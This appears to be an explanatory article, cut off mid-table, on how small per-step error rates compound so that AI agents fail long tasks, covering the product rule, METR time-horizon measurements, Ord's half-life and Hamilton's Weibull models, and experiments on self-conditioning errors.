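# How small errors at each step make AI agents fail long tasks

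## How can an agent that is right 95% of the time fail almost every long task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, until it stops or runs out of time. Each action or decision is a step. Agents search the web, edit files, run code and fill in forms. Developers usually grade them pass or fail on end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task without help. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, even for models that rarely make a mistake on a single step. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the title phrase to mean this difference between a model's skill at one step and its reliability over many. The gap arises partly because the chances of success at each step multiply.

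*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of booking a flight. The agent checks the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight, applies any discount, and then picks a flight by cost and travel time. Suppose the search returns 15 flights. Three checks on each make 45 steps, and running the search, applying the discount, choosing the flight, entering the passenger's details and paying bring the total to 50. If the agent does each step correctly 95% of the time, and any error spoils the booking, it books the right flight in about one attempt out of thirteen.

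### The product rule

A step is necessary if the task cannot succeed without it. The step success rate, written p, is the chance that the agent does a step correctly, given that it did the earlier ones correctly. Of 100 attempts at the booking, 95 on average get past the first step. Of those 95, 95% get past the second, which leaves about 90, and the third step leaves about 86. Some 60 attempts are still free of error after ten steps, 28 after twenty-five, and fewer than 8 after fifty. For a task of n necessary steps, all with the same success rate, the chance of completing the task is

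P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

and for the booking it is 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077, or 7.7%.

| Step success rate | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

In this calculation, the agent has the same 95% chance of getting the fiftieth step right as the first. But an agent that kept going after its mistakes would make 2.5 errors on average over the 50 steps, so few attempts reach the fiftieth step without an error.

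Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. At 95% per step, an agent has a 27.7% chance of completing 25 steps and a 7.7% chance of completing 50. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, also points out that under this model it does not matter how finely one divides the task. If the booking is divided into ten stages of five steps each, the agent has a 77.4% chance of completing each stage, and its chance of completing all ten is 0.774^10, which is again 7.7%.

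If a system works only when all its components work, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. Two components with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, lower than either. Engineers worked out this rule for machines long before anyone applied it to language models. It is now known as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on testing the German V-1 missile during the Second World War. According to the UAH Archives' *Robert Lusser Collection*, he developed it in Huntsville, Alabama, after rejoining Wernher von Braun's rocket team there in 1953. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* lists him among the first to see a need for reliability engineering as a separate discipline.

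This was not obvious to the engineers of the time. According to an instrumentation textbook reposted by Technocrazed, they first assumed that a system was as reliable as its weakest component, then that it was as reliable as its average component. The mathematician Erich Pieruschka later helped them see that they had to multiply the reliabilities of all the components. For the flight booking, both earlier guesses give 95%.

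### How many steps an agent can complete

The rule also works in the other direction. Instead of fixing the number of steps and asking for the chance of success, one can fix a success rate s and ask how many steps the agent can complete at that rate. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

which Sinha and colleagues state as their first proposition. For an even chance of success at p = 0.95, this is 0.693 / 0.0513, or about 13.5 steps.

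| Step success rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 4.4 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

As per-step accuracy p rises, the 50% length grows slowly at first and then very fast, because it depends on how often the agent is wrong. When the error rate 1 − p is small, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of the errors and increases the length from 1 step to 1.2. Going from 90% to 95%, also five points, removes half of the errors and doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten and increases the length from 69 steps to 693.

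People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. A comment reproduced in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a LessWrong essay, treats it as bad news because halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat and would only double the length. Sinha and colleagues treat it as good news because progress that looks slow on short tests can hide fast growth in the length of tasks a model can finish. Suppose the 50% length starts at one step and doubles with every new generation of models. The step success rate then has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone who tested the models only on single steps would see gains shrink from 21 points to one and might well conclude that progress had stalled. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to keep halving the error rate, which can't be worked out from the formula.

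Tasks must be much shorter if the user needs high reliability. Ord notes that the ratio between the task lengths at two success rates is the same for every value of p. The 80% length is about a third of the 50% length, the 90% length about a seventh, and the 99% length about a seventieth. An agent with an even chance of finishing 693 steps can therefore complete only about ten with 99% reliability, and the booking agent can't reach 99% for even one step.

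### Four assumptions

The product rule in the form pⁿ assumes that every step is necessary, all steps have the same success rate, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. Real tasks can violate any of these assumptions.

Errors at some steps do not affect the outcome. If the agent misreads the baggage allowance of a flight that was far too expensive anyway, it can still book the right flight. Counting such steps in n makes the predicted success rate too low.

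Some steps are harder than others. Reading a departure time, for example, is easier than working out whether a discount applies. The chance of completing a task is the product of the success rates of its steps. For a given average, this product is largest when the rates are all equal, so uneven rates lower the chance of success. In the extreme case, an agent that gets 49 steps right 97% of the time and always fails the remaining one never books a flight, even though its average is still 95%.

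The chance of getting every step right is always the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the steps are independent, a tester can measure the success rate on single steps and multiply the results. Dependence between steps can make the actual success rate higher or lower than that product. Suppose half of all bookings are easy, with a step success rate of 99%, and half are hard, with a rate of 91%. The average is 95%, but the agent completes 31% of the bookings, four times what multiplying the average rate would predict, because nearly all its successes are easy bookings. Dependence can also lower the success rate, since an error that stays in the text the model is reading may make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this, in which the failure rate grows by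 a constant factor at every step, but offers it as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed chance of error per step. They studied tasks such as arithmetic, where a model has to repeat similar operations many times. They argue that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that weighs earlier text when producing the next piece, and that a wrong output appears once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong outputs. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though they also report cases where it did not.

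An agent that notices it has searched for the wrong date can repair the error by searching again. This adds a few steps, but the booking can still succeed.

### LeCun's argument about generated text

The best-known use of the product rule in AI concerns text rather than agents. An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on those already written. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, argued in 2023 that text produced this way is bound to go wrong as it gets longer. He made the argument that March, among other places, at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A slide from a Harvard lecture a year later, LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, states it most briefly. Let e be the probability that any one token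 takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the same claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

This is the product rule with tokens in place of steps, so the lengths in the table above also apply here. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. A page of English is several hundred tokens long, and current models write coherent text that runs to many pages. So either fatal tokens are much rarer than one in a thousand, or errors in text do not follow the formula's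 assumptions.

LeCun acknowledges that his argument assumes errors are independent, which he calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in the systems people use are constant, independent and impossible to recover from. He proposes testing LeCun's formula against an alternative in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step. His post describes this comparison but reports no results.

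A commenter on the LessWrong essay, identified in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) as the writer Gwern, objected that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice it and correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again within one text, which cannot happen if every error is final.

Arbuzov and colleagues themselves make a different reply, namely that most wrong tokens are not fatal. A clumsy synonym or a slip of grammar leaves the meaning intact. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, where the model commits itself to a fact, a logical connection or a change of topic, and the rest, where grammar and the preceding text leave little room to go wrong. With a separate error rate for each group, the formula becomes

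P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non is close to zero. They put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%. The difference this makes is large. At a 1% error rate a text of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000 of being correct under LeCun's formula. If only 90 of those tokens can do any harm, the chance is 40%.

This alone doesn't make long texts reliable. If key tokens remain 9% of the total, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them, and its chance of success is about one in 8,500. Reliability falls more slowly but still exponentially. To avoid exponential decline, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. If it grows with the logarithm of the text's length, reliability falls as a power of the length; if it stops growing, reliability stops falling too. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and describe their work as a synthesis of other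 people's findings, since nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9% figure is also an imperfect proxy for the share of key tokens, because it measures how many tokens depend on distant context. An error in a token that doesn't depend on distant context can also make the text fail. For example, a wrong digit in a sum may depend only on the line above.

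The reply seriously weakens LeCun's argument about tokens, but it weakens the arithmetic for agents much less. One step of the flight booking may take the model hundreds of tokens, most of them harmless, so counting every token would grossly overstate the danger. But the 50 in the example counts only necessary steps. It already excludes the harmless tokens, so it corresponds to k in the revised formula.

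## How fast does agents' success fall as tasks get longer?

Applying the product rule to a real task requires knowing how many necessary steps the task has, and hardly anyone has counted. The largest set of measurements uses human time instead. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on a task and then measures how often an AI agent completes it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

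METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A two-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

### From timed humans to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one three-second task, a person picks out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code for a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster.

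METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that they worked in the same computer environment as the agents and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times as the task's length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

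METR leaves failed human attempts out when it measures a task's length because, according to its January 2026 note, people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task (METR, 2026). Treating a failure after three hours as a sign that the task takes more than three hours would make the measured lengths longer. When METR has no usable human time for a task, an expert estimates one. Such estimates make up 29% of the current suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

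METR then ran each agent about eight times on every task (it now does six runs) and marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR counts any score below human level as a failure.

The last stage is to fit a curve to the results, separately for each model. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

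where β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. On a graph with the logarithm of task length along the bottom, this is the S-shaped logistic curve, so statisticians call it log-logistic.

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the agent's horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. An agent with a one-hour horizon then has even odds at one hour, odds of 1 to 2 (33%) at two hours, and odds of 1 to 4 (20%) at four hours. On 15-minute tasks, its odds are 4 to 1 (80%). In general, the 80% horizon, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

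Both horizons therefore come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. If an agent gets better at hard tasks, which it completes about a fifth of the time, its 80% horizon may even shrink, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

### METR's values before and after March 2026

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) published these values for it, among others:

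| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the calculation. Its fitting program had penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. For strong models this made the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to a note on modelling choices that METR (2026) published later that month. The values in the table predate the correction, so they are not directly comparable with later ones.

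After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, the longest of any model METR had measured at the time. Its 80% horizon works out to about 1 hour 10 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

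Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires both tasks it usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. METR had almost none of the longer ones left. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. METR (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. With so few long tasks, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve and on a handful of tasks. For example, leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

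The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which would make the horizons of the best models too long.

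Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

### Ord's half-life

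METR chose its curve because it fits the data reasonably well, without any theory of why agents fail. Ord proposed one in 2025. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, here the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. Success then falls by half with every additional half-life, just as a radioactive substance decays:

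P(success) = 2^(−t/T50)

The half-life T50 in this formula is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the formula is the product rule with task length measured in minutes of human time instead of steps. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds for each of the 50 steps of the flight booking, or 25 minutes in total. An agent with a 95% step success rate has a half-life of 13.5 steps, which take the person 6 minutes 45 seconds. The booking therefore lasts 3.7 half-lives, and the agent's chance of completing it is 2^(−3.7), which is again 7.7%.

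Ord drew exponential curves over METR's graphs for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. He noted that the exponential model would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months, since halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon. He made no formal statistical comparison in the paper but called for one.

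Under the model, as under the product rule, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.322 times as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in METR's first results, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

Later models fit the prediction much less well. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its predicted 80% horizon was 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes, only 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Both measured horizons predate the March correction, which would have brought them closer together, but Claude Opus 4.6 has a ratio of only 0.10 even after the correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not an isolated case among the early models, for which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter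 than the 50% ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. All these ratios are below the predicted 0.322, whereas chance errors would put some above it.

The individual ratios are still very imprecise. The confidence interval for that first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. A few failures on very easy tasks can also distort the ratio. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so failing some of them makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, and the ratio more than doubled to over 0.22, which is closer to Ord's prediction but still below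 it.

### Does the hazard rate fall?

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant hazard in January 2026. He fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which extends Ord's model by one parameter:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has completed the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

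Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote in February 2026 that this result changed his mind. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

They describe the size of the effect differently. Hamilton writes that leading models cluster between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes the values as clustered around 0.6. The difference is considerable, as the formula shows for agents with the same 50% horizon:

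| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of T50 | 84% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T50 | 25% | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 9% | 20% | 31% |

Ord's original half-life model is still a good approximation at k = 0.9. At k = 0.6, an agent succeeds three times as often as the model predicts on tasks four times as long as its horizon, but it also fails more often than predicted on short tasks. A lower k is therefore neither better nor worse in itself.

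Improvements in AI models have come almost entirely from the other parameter, which stretches the curve along the time axis. Hamilton found no relation between k and model size. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception because the ratio between its two horizons is 0.09, which corresponds to a k of about 0.48, compared with 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Hamilton's fit gave Claude Opus 4.5 a k similar to other agents', which Ord found puzzling and thought might be due to noise. Hamilton also warns that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data.

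### How people compare

The last column of the table, k = 0.37, is Hamilton's estimate for humans. Ord had noticed in 2025 that METR's curve for people flattens out. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, that would leave 6% success at six hours and less than 1% at twelve, yet people were still succeeding more than 20% of the time on the longest of these tasks. (Ord's paper gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the two lengths. These are arithmetical slips, and correcting them strengthens his point.)

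One explanation is that people are better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Hamilton favours this explanation and suggests that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. If he is right, agents lack an ability that they have not so far gained from larger models.

But the human curve is weak evidence for this. It combines people of different abilities, and Ord showed that such a combination produces a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate is constant. The weaker people fail early, and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks. The recorded failures are also hard to interpret. Of 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than a minute, 286 succeeded, and METR says that many failures had nothing to do with the task. People also give up on short tasks for such reasons, which lowers the left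 end of the curve and makes k smaller. According to a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, METR has also acknowledged that its human testers were not especially well motivated, despite the bonuses.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one. The data favoured the Weibull for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others, and slightly favoured the log-logistic when all the models were analysed together. In a different test in March 2026, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same steepness for all models, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate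 a separate steepness for each.

The curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide at the task lengths with enough data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 80% success at 15 minutes, 33% at two hours and 20% at four hours. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 74%, 35% and 20%. With a couple of hundred tasks of very uneven difficulty, nobody could reliably distinguish these predictions.

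At 99% success, the log-logistic curve gives this agent a horizon of 36 seconds, while the Weibull curve gives 3 seconds. Ord's original model gives 52 seconds. Hamilton's upper value of k = 0.9 would raise the Weibull horizon to 33 seconds, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about ten even if the Weibull curve is right. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. He also notes that much useful work needs 99% reliability.

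Better measurements would take a lot of work. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton calculates that detecting differences at failure rates around one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. For now, any 99% horizon quoted for an agent depends mostly on which curve was chosen to estimate it.

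### A falling hazard without any learning

METR's results record only whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong. Hamilton infers the hazard rate by comparing short tasks with long ones, and these are different tasks. The low values of k therefore do not show that agents avoid accumulating errors and get better over time, though Hamilton reads them as a reassuring sign of this.

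Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to make the hazard rate fall. In the earlier booking example, half the tasks were easy and half were hard. The agent got each step right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 91% of the time on the hard ones, and these rates stayed the same from the first step to the last.

In the combined results, the agent fails 5% of the time at the first step. Among the attempts that survive ten steps, 3.4% fail at the next one, and among those that reach the fiftieth step, only 1.1% fail there. The failure rate falls because nearly all the hard bookings have failed by then, so almost every surviving attempt is at an easy one. From the combined results alone, the agent would seem to become more careful as it went along. The mixture's 80% length is about 4.6 steps, which is 0.25 times its 50% length of about 18.7 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same ratio, even though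 every booking in the mixture follows Ord's original model exactly.

Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, in which case the hazard rate could be constant within every task and still appear to fall across the suite. Hamilton's result rules out a single half-life for the whole suite, but each task may still have its own. For a task drawn at random from the suite, the shallower curve better predicts an agent's chance of success. But if a user doubles the length of one particular task by adding more of the same work, and that task has a constant hazard rate, the chance of success is squared, in line with the product rule.

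Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Tasks labelled as one hour long will include some that really take 20 minutes and others that take three hours, which flattens the curve. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes and the 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 16 minutes, which raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to 0.17. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, measurement error explains part of the apparent fall in the hazard rate, and the rest needs another explanation, such as uneven difficulty.

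### Longer tasks are also harder

All these analyses use the time a task takes a human as a measure of how many steps the agent must complete. That time also reflects difficulty, and Hamilton notes that the number of steps and the difficulty are almost impossible to separate in METR's data. The eight-hour task, writing code for a graphics processor, has more steps than the nine-minute bug fix, but it also requires specialised knowledge that the bug fix doesn't. An agent without that knowledge would fail however reliable it was at everything else.

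METR's choice of tasks strengthens the connection. It wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people could not easily divide up, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, much of the flight booking would hardly count as a long task, because 15 people could each check one flight. METR thus tries to leave out the kind of repetitive work to which the product rule applies most directly.

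Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If human time were simply proportional to the number of equally difficult steps, a 30-minute task would have fifteen times as many steps as a 2-minute one and be clearly harder.

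Human time also depends on who does the work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it. Agents' success also depends on the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time, and found that each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. In METR's January note, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by sight. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

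A falling success curve doesn't by itself prove that errors multiply. An agent with a 95% success rate at each step completes 60% of ten-step tasks. If the tasks grow to 20 steps, it completes 36%. If they stay at ten steps but become harder, so that the step success rate drops to 90%, it completes 35%. Pass-or-fail scores would be almost the same in both cases, so researchers would need a record of what the agent did at each step to tell them apart.

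## Does one error lead to more, and do agents recover?

Sinha and colleagues recorded every step of a task that stays equally simple however long it lasts. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The model doesn't need to plan, because it is given the word to look up, and it doesn't need any knowledge of its own, because the dictionary is in its instructions.

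The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructed to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first step right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error, which a test of only the first step would not have shown. By the product rule, that chance corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step, the same as the booking agent's.

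The researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. By this measure, the success rate per turn fell as the task went on.

When the researchers kept the total number of words fixed but gave them to the models in larger or smaller batches, the results changed. This also conflicts with the product rule, under which the grouping of steps makes no difference. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very small or very large batches and failed badly with medium-sized ones.

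### Planted errors

Accuracy might fall because the text the model has to read gets longer, or because that text contains more of the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run both happen at once. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy is even lower with a history of the same length that contains more errors, the errors caused the further drop.

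Both effects appeared. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless history. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect with a flawless history, so length alone hardly affected them over 100 turns. But planted errors lowered their accuracy too, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. The experiment is good evidence that errors cause more errors, because the researchers chose where to put them.

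Thinking models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. One possible reason for the difference is that training rewards thinking models for success instead of for continuing the text. Another is that they work out each turn afresh, since the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

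Deleting old turns also helped an ordinary model, Gemma3-12B. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text because the checks took up so much of it. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models could add up no more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in nearly 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to one in about 540. These rates are for adding up a list, which a model can split into groups and subtotal, so the steps need not form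 a single chain. Nothing suggests that these models were nearly as reliable at the varied steps of an agent's work.

The evidence for self-conditioning is weaker in agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent may also do this because it has no better approach.

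Self-conditioning also has no effect on the chance of a flawless run, because the step success rate p excludes steps that follow an error. Qwen3-32B's fall below 50% within 15 turns reflects only first errors, which self-conditioning cannot have caused. Self-conditioning harms runs in which the agent could still have repaired the first error.

### Does success fall faster than the product rule predicts?

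In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that one error leads to more, because errors persist from one step to the next. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (more than 2 hours). With three attempts per task and two ways of running each model, this came to 23,392 runs.

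To predict success on long tasks with the product rule, they treated a long task as four short ones in a row and raised each model's success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which was predicted to complete 33% of the long tasks but completed 22%. The other models show a different pattern. This table gives results from the simpler of the two ways of running the models, with predictions calculated by the same fourth-power method.

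| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed | Very long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
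| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

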